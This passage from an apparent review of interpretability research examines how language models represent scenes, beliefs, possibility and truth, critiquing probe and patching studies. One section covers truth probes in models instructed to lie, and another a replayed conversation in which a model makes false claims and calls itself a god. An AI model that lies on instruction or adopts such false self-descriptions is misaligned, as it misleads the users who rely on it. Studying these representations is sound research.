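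This qualifies Tang and colleagues' finding. A sentence about a change does leave some information about the objects involved in the activations, but an ordinary model mostly answers by going back to the original description. It is uncertain how complete that information is, because the add-on may have learned to work out part of the answer itself, the same problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address for probes. The add-on also generalised poorly. After training on numbers from 10 to 25, it mostly failed when the answers were between 30 and 45. An add-on trained on three kinds of box operation answered "nothing" to all 256 questions about a fourth.

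### Cups, bottles and what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied the same kind of retrieval in stories where two people fill containers, and they call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of an ordering ID. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token next to useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token.

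To check this, the researchers made predictions about what would happen if they copied a hidden state from one story into another. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a presentation of the work for the ICLR conference in 2026, give this pair of stories:

| | Original story | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
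| Second event | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
| What Carla believes the cup contains | Coffee | Tea |

The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from the other story into the original one. If that state already contained the payload, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contained only the pointer to the first drink mentioned, the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories.

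Both predictions held in Llama-3-70B, at different depths. Copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Between those layers, the model apparently uses the pointer to fetch the word. The "beer" result is especially good evidence, because a copied state that only carried over the other story's answer could not produce it.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order of two events in a story and changed nothing else. The scene and the correct answer stayed the same, but the hidden states differed because each drink now had a different ordering ID. When the researchers swapped the two drinks' states between the versions at layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the wrong drink. Reordering sentences can therefore change how a model represents a scene without changing its answer.

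The stories can also include sentences about who can see whom. In one, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. If the story instead says that Karen can observe Max, the model should answer "coffee". The jar contains coffee in both versions, so the sentence about whether Karen can observe Max changes only what she knows.

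Prakash and colleagues took the hidden states for the sentences about visibility from another story, in which one character can see the other, and copied them into Karen's story. At layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". After layer 31, copying the states of the question and answer tokens instead had the same effect. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both sets. They attribute this to the pointer and the address having separated by then, so that replacing only one leaves them mismatched.

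The mechanism also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But each story has only two characters and two containers, and the researchers used only cases the model answered correctly. With so few characters, they also couldn't establish exactly what the visibility sentence's payload contains.

Olmo2-13B, a smaller open model, gave less consistent answers in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In each story, one character moves an object and so knows where it is. The correct answer is therefore that this character will look in the new place, but the model's answers depended on whether the other character had seen the move and whether the question used a verb such as "thinks". The experiment measured only answer probabilities, not hidden states.

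### Small changes to a conversation

In conversation, people often leave the listener to infer the state of an object. If someone asks whether you left oranges in the garage and you reply that you left the watermelons there, you imply that the oranges are somewhere else. In *PRAGWORLD* (2026), Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations like this one and asked yes-or-no questions about them. They used seven kinds of change, such as replacing "watermelons" with "oranges", "two" with "three", "and" with "or", or "didn't" with "did". Only some of the changes reverse the correct answer.

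The table gives accuracy for four of the ten models on the 500 conversations the researchers wrote by hand. "All versions" is the share of conversations for which a model answered correctly about the original and every altered version.

| | Original | Altered | All versions | When the answer is "Yes" | When the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 70.9% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 93.7% |
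| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6% | 74.1% | 49.0% | 66.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 54.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1% | 53.2% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 98.7% |

Vashistha and colleagues take the low scores for getting all versions right as evidence that the models' representations are brittle, but scattered errors could also produce low scores. A model that got each of five questions right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 24% of the time. The models scored at most a few points lower on the altered conversations than on the originals, so the changes themselves seem to have done little harm. The larger problem, shown in the last two columns, is that the models strongly preferred "No", as did those that Dong and colleagues tested on tools. This alone would make them fail whenever a set of versions included a question whose answer was "Yes".

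Some of the answers are also debatable. The researchers take "some grapefruits are in the playroom" to mean that not all of them are, and "apples or oranges" to mean only one of the two. People often mean this, but a model that interprets the words literally would score lower without misrepresenting anything.

The researchers set the MLP's output to zero in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini at a time and measured accuracy again. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose. Layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, while layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. The harmful layers mattered most when "and" had been changed to "or" and least when two objects had swapped places.

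These labels are weak evidence of how the model represents a scene. A layer counts as harmful if switching it off raises accuracy by any amount, so a few layers could get this label by chance. Because the models answer "No" too often, switching off a layer could also raise accuracy just by making "Yes" more likely.

Further training on similar conversations partly supports this reading. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on all versions from 20% to 49%. The model's accuracy rose from 17% to 64% on questions whose answer was "Yes" and fell from 99% to 87% on the others. Much of the gain therefore came from answering "Yes" more often, although the model probably also became better at telling the cases apart.

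Vashistha and colleagues compared hidden states directly for a few examples by copying states from the altered conversation into the original and measuring the model's confidence in the altered answer. In a version of Phi-3.5-mini with the further training, copying had little effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect began at layer 5 and mostly disappeared after layer 15. In these examples, the changed wording altered an internal state that affected the answer. But the models had answered both versions correctly, so the comparison doesn't show what goes wrong when a model misses a change.

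### Boxes, keys and unfamiliar labels

Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes a 2023 test of ChatGPT that varied the labels for a scene while keeping the scene the same. The prompt described ten boxes and ten keys, and at each step someone opened a box and took a key. ChatGPT had to give 20 true-or-false answers, saying whether each box was open and whether the person had each key.

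With ordinary labels and five solved steps in the prompt, the model got 95% of the individual answers right but the full list right only 36% of the time. These figures are consistent with scattered mistakes, since 0.95 to the 20th power is about 0.36. When random letters replaced labels such as "OPENED" and "BOX", the model got the full list right 52% of the time, although with 50 prompts per version this difference could be due to chance.

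Reversing the meanings of "True" and "False" had a much larger effect. ChatGPT then got 79% of the individual answers right and the full list right only 2% of the time. The boxes and keys were in the same states as before, so the extra errors may have arisen when ChatGPT converted those states into the required labels. But Yang measured only the answers, and the unusual instructions could also have disrupted ChatGPT's tracking of the boxes.

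Yang also replaced the first few steps with a statement of the situation they led to. With ordinary labels, the share of fully correct lists rose from 36% to 60%. This suggests that it helps to describe where things are now instead of how they got there. The result fits Tang and colleagues' account, since a model that puts the scene together only when asked would have fewer statements to combine. A model that kept a running record would also benefit, because it would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

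## Scenes presented as real, fictional or impossible

The probes for boxes and beakers test for what is where. A prompt also conveys whether the scene it describes is real, unlikely, impossible or meaningless, and one word can change that. "Chilling a drink using ice" describes an ordinary event, while "chilling a drink using fire" could be a mistake, a riddle or a line from a fantasy novel.

Both phrases come from *Shades of Zero* (2025). Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 event descriptions with a different ending for each of four categories. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into the categories, and a group of 50 to rate each event's likelihood from 0 to 100. The table's last two columns are averages over all the descriptions in a category.

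| "Chilling a drink using …" | Category | People who chose that category | Likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| snow | Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| fire | Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| yesterday | Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as about equally unlikely. But the categories aren't sharply separated. People called 24% of the impossible events nonsense, and some camping refrigerators chill drinks with a gas flame, which may sound impossible.

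Hu and colleagues tested five neural language models, and the average probability the models gave the endings fell with each successive category in the table. But a sentence's probability also depends on which words tend to occur together. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, yet "research" and "microscope" often appear in the same text. Probability is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a model represents an event as possible.

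### Difference vectors between categories

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the categories in hidden states instead. They ran each model on pairs such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." and recorded the hidden state h of the final full stop. Subtracting one state from the other and averaging over all the pairs gives what they call a modal difference vector:

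v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

To classify a new pair of sentences, they computed v · h for each and labeled the sentence with the higher value as the probable one. Guessing would be right half the time. They built a separate vector for each of the six possible pairs of categories, and chose the layer by testing on sentences left out of the averaging.

The harder test used sentences that break different rules, taken from three other studies. Someone being born with two wings violates biology, and "The laptop bought the teacher" gives a laptop a role that only a person can have. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors on average matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories in those studies. In the microscope example, where the sensible alternative was "traveler", probability tended to favour the wrong sentence,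 while the vectors tended to favour the right one. The vectors also distinguished "The laptop bought the teacher" from "The teacher bought the laptop", which they could not have done if they reflected only the words present, because both sentences contain the same words.

Smaller models did worse, and in them sentence probability better distinguished probable sentences from inconceivable ones. The distinctions emerged in much the same order as model size, layer depth and training increased. Inconceivable sentences first became distinct from all others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

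Comparing two sentences shows which one is further along the vector, but not whether either one counts as impossible. A comparison with human judgements comes closer to showing this, because it uses each sentence's own position. Lepori and colleagues fitted a regression to sentences' positions along three of the vectors to predict how people would classify a sentence left out of the fitting. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who call each event possible.

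| Event | Actual | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also predicted all three sets of human judgements in the study better than probability did. These judgements are opinions, which can differ from the facts. Almost half the participants said it was impossible to stay awake for more than five days, but people have done so.

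The positions also correlated with people's ratings of the sentences. The probable–improbable vector tracked how likely an event seemed, and the impossible–inconceivable vector tracked how easily people could picture it.

The evidence that models use these vectors is weaker. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards the impossible, it continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "snake" instead of "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Llama-3.2-3B, steered towards the inconceivable, still wrote about people hitting a ball with a bat. Overall, the steered text was less probable under the unsteered model, but almost any large disturbance would have that effect. The researchers compared steered text only with unsteered text, not with text steered by random vectors of the same length.

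The first version of *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reported the same main results. The 2026 version adds a test in which leaving out any one of the three vectors worsened predictions of people's four-way choices. Two independent studies support parts of the account but do not repeat the experiment. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) built a plausibility direction in a similar way in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Adding it in late layers strongly affected the model's judgements, but adding it in early layers had almost no effect.

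Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements about 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a square and a circle. On cases it hadn't seen, a probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Classifiers that used only a statement's length or wording reached at most 0.54. But every coherent statement was a control written to accompany an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected some other difference between controls and the rest, and Lee doesn't claim to have found a concept of impossibility.

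### Factual answers over a conversation

Lepori and colleagues used isolated sentences, but in a conversation, earlier messages can also suggest what to treat as real. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"

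They added each of the two answers in turn, recorded the hidden state of the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a probe to predict whether the answer was factual. The probe therefore scores both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. The researchers then added up a margin over all the questions:

margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

If the probe scores the correct answer to a question +3 and the wrong answer −2, that question contributes the difference, +5. If the scores are −1 and +2 after a conversation, the question contributes −3, because the probe now scores the wrong answer as more factual.

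The user announced that it was "opposite day", and two sample answers followed, one of them placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. This was enough to turn the margin on other science questions negative. The probe was apparently detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the factual answer in each.

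The researchers then tested this probe after replaying two longer conversations to Gemma as though it had produced them. One was a published discussion of whether a model is conscious. In the other, written by Google's Gemini, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

In both cases, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

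| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra questions are the better evidence, because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences) is open to dispute. The result also didn't depend on a script written by someone else, since the margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies.

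In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung depending on which side Gemma was playing. The margin partly recovered when one more exchange had the model criticise its claims about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed little. The researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result in a different model, Qwen3 14B, because it answered the harder questions too unreliably even without a conversation.

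### Stories, invented places and historical characters

Openly fictional text had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested two conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contains one. The margin barely changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious, but still much less than after the conversation on the same subject.

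The difference may come from how the model presents the strange claims rather than from the label "story". In the conversations it makes them in its own voice, while in the stories it narrates them. A closer comparison would use identical claims, once as the model's own statements and once as a character's. This matters for described scenes because a user who writes "my cup is sealed at the top" isn't asking the model to play anyone.

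Models may also separate fact from fiction more easily when the fiction is familiar. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 statements, then asked whether a true claim was true, false or neither. Some statements came from known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others named unfamiliar invented places, such as Norminsk. Across 21 models, the unfamiliar inventions generally led models to abandon more of their correct answers, often more than half. Answering "neither" counted as abandoning a correct answer, so part of the effect may come from models choosing that option more readily after a list of meaningless names.

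Role-play doesn't always reverse a probe's reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. Their probe scored false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, only a little higher than false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Both scored well below true claims.

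This is hard to reconcile with the chakra result. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the claims in the user's message, and Lampinen and colleagues probed them in the model's answer. That difference probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the claims in the model's turn. The two studies also used different models, probes and kinds of role. A prompt that names a historical figure may affect a model less than a transcript in which the model has already made false claims for several turns.

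### A changed scene or a changed code

A probe's score can change between two wordings even if the model represents the scene identically in both. In a simplified picture, let z be +1 if the model represents a claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false, and let the probe's score be

score = cz + b

Fitting the probe on one wording makes c positive and b roughly zero for that wording. If a true claim gets a negative score in another wording, z may have flipped, meaning the model now represents the claim as false; c may have flipped, meaning the model encodes the same content with the opposite sign; or b may have fallen, which lowers every score by the same amount.

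*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In those layers, a direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. A probe for "the car is in the garage" could therefore misclassify "the car is not in the garage" even if the model has made no error. By the middle layers, the dominant direction works for both kinds of sentence.

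A probe can also fail when only the format of the prompt changes. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe on plain text and tested it on similar statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still distinguished true statements from false ones at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92), but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. If they had applied it to the persona prompts at those layers, they could have mistaken an effect of the format for a change in the model's beliefs.

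Other probes work well on text unlike the text they were fitted on. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes fitted on the exam questions themselves. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that grammar probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only about one percentage point on implausible ones. Researchers have to check whether a probe transfers for each property, layer and pair of wordings.

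An offset b is the easiest problem to remove, because it cancels when researchers compare two claims in the same wording, as the difference vectors and the margin both do. To detect a flipped c, researchers can include claims that the new wording shouldn't affect. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their generic questions, whose margin stayed positive while the margin for the conversation's topic reversed. That rules out a change of code for all claims, though the code could still have changed for that topic alone. They also chose the layer partly by how well the generic questions could be read from it in those same conversations, but this is a minor concern because results were similar across layers.

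Another control is to fit a new probe on the second wording. Lampinen and colleagues did not do this for the two conversations. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted new probes for models told either to answer honestly or to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions under the two instructions were nearly parallel in early layers, then perpendicular, and almost opposite by the late layers. The left-right direction changed in the same way when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. The new probes could still separate the two cases, so the information was still present, but a probe using the old direction would have misclassified it.

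Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model rotating its representation, but two directions that never rotate could produce the same pattern. Suppose a hidden state contains a truth component t and, at right angles to it, a component a for the answer the model is about to give. True and false statements then differ by t + a when the model is honest and by t − a when it lies. The cosine of the angle between those two directions is

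(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

This value is 1 before the model has prepared an answer, 0 when the components are equally strong, and close to −1 when the answer component is much stronger. The researchers kept only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so the lying answers were always the opposite of the honest ones. Patching a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones shifted both the answer and the angle, as expected on either account.

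Averaging t + a and t − a cancels a and leaves t. Averaging the original and reversed tool questions separated caution from a preference for "No" in the same way. Fitting one probe on honest and lying prompts together has much the same effect, as did the opposite-day correction. But the chakra conversation reversed even the probe with the opposite-day correction, so a simple instruction to invert answers can't be the whole explanation.

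Steering in both contexts would test more directly whether a direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a direction for answering "Yes". This pushed it towards "Yes" without a conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the one about chakras. But they took this direction from the token before the answer, so the test doesn't apply directly to the factuality probe.

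None of these experiments puts a physically impossible event, such as chilling a drink with fire, into a context that makes it possible. One could begin a prompt with "In this story, fire cools whatever it touches" and measure where "Someone chilled a drink using fire" falls along the probable–impossible vector. If it moved towards the probable end while "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" stayed where it was, the model would probably be representing a different scene. If both sentences moved together, the opening line might only have shifted sentences along the vector regardless of their content.

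## Whether models register an unstated requirement and fail to use it

When Wunderlich asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question, it noted in one answer that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash anyway, but then recommended walking. Models do much the same with requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,145 of these requests, favouring wordings that had already caused a model to fail. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway on 44% of them.

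A wrong answer that never mentions the unstated requirement is harder to interpret, because the model's hidden states may contain the requirement without the model using it, or the model may never have worked it out. Li, Krishnan and Padman argue for the first explanation in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, based on probes and patching in two open-weight models. They call missed requirements a routing problem, meaning that the information is inside the model but doesn't affect its decision.

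### Four versions and four conditions

The study uses 100 scenarios, each in four versions. The paper doesn't include any of them, so this table adapts a scenario from the 500-question benchmark that the study draws on, and the two added sentences are only illustrations.

| Version | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | I need to get my car washed for a trip. The car wash is five minutes away. Should I walk or drive? | Drive |
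| Removed | I need to pick up a gift card at the car wash. It is five minutes away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk |
| Explicit | The Active prompt plus "A car has to be at the car wash to be washed." | Drive |
| Filler | The Active prompt plus "The building next door has a red brick front." | Drive |

The researchers then set four conditions, with thresholds, and tested Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B against them.

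| Condition | Measure | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of a linear probe at telling Active from Removed prompts | Above 80% | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Symmetry | Gap in the probe's accuracy between the two versions | At most 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's preference for the correct answer | At least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
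| Repair, Active prompts | Change in log-odds after patching from the Explicit prompt | More than +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, Removed prompts | The same | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

For the probes, the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They kept all versions of a scenario together when they divided the data, so they never tested a probe on a scenario they had used to train it.

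The repair test copied the last token's state from the Explicit prompt into the Active or Removed prompt for the same scenario, at the layer where the probe did best. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average log-odds of the correct answer on Active prompts from +1.40 (odds of about 4 to 1) to +7.78 (about 2,400 to 1). On Removed prompts, the average fell from +1.66 to +0.82. In GPT-OSS-20B, neither average changed noticeably.

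Li, Krishnan and Padman say a model has the bottleneck they describe if it passes the knowledge, symmetry and repair conditions but fails the routing condition. By that definition, only Qwen3-14B has it. But they call GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of a routing failure because its probe worked and the patch had no effect, even though the model failed the repair condition.

### What the filler sentence rules out

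Across 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 29 percentage points higher with the requirement than with the filler. What the sentence says therefore matters, and the benefit of stating the requirement doesn't come only from adding text to the prompt.

Part of this difference arises because the filler lowered accuracy in all 14 models, by 2 to 16 points. Llama 4 Scout, which had the largest difference, got 79% of the Active prompts right, 93% with the requirement added and 63% with the filler. The fillers were stock sentences that a program assigned to scenarios, so some may have read oddly. In the later human-validated pairs, the extra clause describes something in the scene, and adding it barely changed accuracy.

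The researchers also cite Gemini 3 Pro as a model whose benefit from hints came entirely from the added text. But their figures show no meaningful benefit, since the model scored 90.7% without the requirement and 91.0% with it.

None of this shows that a model had inferred the requirement beforehand. Stating a fact should help a model that never inferred it at least as much as one that inferred it but didn't use it.

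### What the probe may have learned

The probe learned to tell Active prompts from Removed ones, which isn't quite the same as detecting a requirement. The two versions use different words, and in the example above, "washed" or "gift card" would be enough to identify the version. The test scenarios were new, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising "gift card", but it could still have learned patterns that the rewrites share, such as errands to collect something small.

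The Removed prompts appear to be the rewrites from the 500-question benchmark. All 14 models' scores on them are within four points of those *The Model Says Walk* reports for the rewrites, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.2% in both papers. The human-validated pairs have almost the same name, CORE-100, but they date from July 2026, after Li, Krishnan and Padman had collected their data on commercial models in May. Only four of 100 older rewrites passed the later audit as minimal pairs. The typical older rewrite differed from its original by 18 token edits, compared with two for the validated pairs, so a probe could have used many differences in wording.

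The results by layer fit this explanation, especially for GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe passed 80% at layer 2 and reached 87.5% at layer 4, and no later layer improved on that by more than half a point. Layer 7 did exactly as well as layer 20, which the researchers chose for patching. Information about words is available in early layers, but an inference about what washing a car requires would probably need more layers.

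The result for Qwen3-14B is less clear. Its probe also reached 80% by layer 3, but accuracy kept rising, to 90% at layer 16 and 94.5% at layer 27. The model may have been doing further inference in those layers, or the last token's representation may just have come to include more of the wording.

A classifier trained on the words alone would have helped settle this. Dong and colleagues ran one on their tool questions, and it did no better than chance. Li, Krishnan and Padman report neither such a baseline nor a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed.

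The probe correctly classified many prompts that Qwen3-14B got wrong, so the hidden states distinguish the two versions in many cases where the answer doesn't. The model missed about 24% of the Active prompts, while the probe misclassified only 11 of 200 prompts. GPT-OSS-20B missed a similar share, and its probe misclassified 24 prompts. These could all be prompts the model missed, but the symmetry result makes that unlikely because it means the probe's errors were spread about evenly over the two versions. The symmetry condition otherwise adds little, since a probe that detected only the wording could also pass it.

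### What a low correlation means

The routing condition assumes that if a model uses the information, its preference for the correct answer will rise and fall with the probe's score. The results fit this assumption poorly, since the model that responded to patching, Qwen3-14B, had the lower correlation. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation reached 0.302 at its best layer, just above the threshold, although Li, Krishnan and Padman describe it as below.

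The measure itself may be unsuitable. Consider a model that uses the requirement perfectly:

| | Probe's score | Log-odds of driving | Log-odds of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active prompt | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Removed prompt | −1 | −2 | +2 |

The probe's score exactly matches the preference for driving but is unrelated to the preference for the correct answer, which is the same in both rows. With some random variation added, the correlation between the score and the preference for the correct answer would be about zero. We should therefore expect a low correlation from a model that uses the requirement well.

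The paper doesn't define the measure for Removed prompts or say whether the correlation combines both versions. Qwen3-14B's average is positive for both versions, and it answers most prompts in each correctly, which suggests that the researchers measured the preference for the correct answer. If they also combined the versions, the routing condition can't distinguish a model that uses the requirement from one that ignores it.

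### What the patch carried over

The patch in Qwen3-14B replaced the last token's entire hidden state about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, the state from the Explicit prompt may already have encoded the answer "drive", so the patch could have transferred the answer without transferring the requirement.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions step by step, then copied individual late-layer states from that reasoning into the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer. Some of the copied states led the model to the correct answer, and this could happen even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

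The result on Removed prompts is the best evidence against this objection. If the copied state contained only "drive", it should have pushed the model towards driving about as strongly when the errand was collecting a gift card as when it was getting the car washed. The shift was 0.84 nats for the gift card, compared with 6.38 for the car wash. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) explains that, in a similar experiment, the layers above a patch keep processing the copied state. Those layers can also attend to earlier tokens in the new prompt, so they may have combined the copied state with the gift card errand. This would explain the smaller shift if the state contained something about washing a car that didn't apply to the errand.

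But an average near zero can also come from large shifts in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't report the spread for this result. The researchers mention a typical variation of about 3 nats. Over 100 scenarios, that would give a standard error of 0.3 nats, so the true average could well lie beyond the 1-nat limit.

A successful patch is also weak support for the claim in the paper's title. The copied state came from a prompt that states the requirement, and it helped because it contained something that the Active state lacked or held only weakly. This would also happen if the model had not inferred the requirement from the Active prompt. To show that the model had the information and did not use it, researchers would need to start from the Active prompt's own state, for example by strengthening the component that the probe reads and checking whether the answer improves.

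It is also unclear how many answers the patch corrected, because the paper reports only the change in Qwen3-14B's average preference for the correct answer to Active prompts. On average, the model already favoured the correct answer before patching.

Li, Krishnan and Padman refer readers to an appendix for checks with shuffled donors, other layers and other token positions. The appendix describes the patching procedure but contains none of these results. The shuffled-donor results would have been especially useful. If a state from a prompt about moving a heavy sofa also made the model choose driving to the car wash, the patch would be adding a general push towards the more laborious option. The case for a specific requirement would be stronger if only the car wash state worked.

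### Why the patch may have failed in GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers measured its preference at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Before patching, the odds of the correct answer at that point were about 1.6 to one on Active prompts and almost even on Removed prompts. Yet when the model wrote its answers, it got 76.5% of Active prompts and 86.8% of Removed prompts right. Its preference at the end of the prompt therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its final answer.

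If the Explicit prompt also left the odds nearly even at that point, its hidden state contained no preference for the patch to transfer, and the patch would fail regardless of what the model had represented. The paper doesn't report the Explicit prompt's own score. Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers at once might succeed where patching one didn't, but that wouldn't help if the model's answer is determined later.

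### Comparison with the validated pairs

The study uses the two patched models to represent different kinds of behaviour. It subtracts each model's accuracy on Removed prompts from its accuracy on Active ones. A result above +0.10 means that the model leans towards the action the constraint requires, and one below −0.10 means that it leans towards the shortcut. Seven of the 14 models leaned towards the required action, five were in between, and the two GPT-OSS models leaned towards the shortcut.

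Nine of the models also answered the human-validated pairs in *The Model Says Walk*. The table compares the two sets of results. Selectivity here is accuracy on Active prompts plus accuracy on Removed prompts, minus 1, which is equivalent to the earlier definition.

| | Selectivity, older prompts | Selectivity, validated pairs | Active minus Removed, older prompts | Active minus Removed, validated pairs |
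|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.61 | 0.84 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.61 | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.19 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.65 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.82 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.71 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.29 | +0.20 |

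The two selectivity rankings agree only moderately (rank correlation of about 0.5). Claude Opus 4.6 moves from seventh to third, and GPT-5.4 from joint third to eighth. The grouping changes more than the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B had the strongest lean towards the shortcut on the older prompts, but on the validated pairs it leans the other way, as all nine models do. Nobody has reported results on the validated pairs for GPT-OSS-20B, the model used for patching, so it isn't clear whether that model has the failure the patching was meant to explain.

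Other results in the study also look unreliable. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step lowered its accuracy by 40 points on the older Removed prompts, but by only about one point on the validated pairs. With its thinking mode on, its reported accuracy on Removed prompts ranged from 4% to −2%, though accuracy can't be negative. The grader may have caused such low scores, since the same research group later found that a grader given a constraint may apply it where it isn't relevant. The probes and patches didn't involve a grader, so this problem doesn't affect them.

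### Features behind a walk-or-drive choice

A researcher can trace what contributes to an answer without choosing one property to test for in advance. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces a model's MLPs with an approximation made of features, which are simpler components that people can often interpret. The researcher then graphs how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output.

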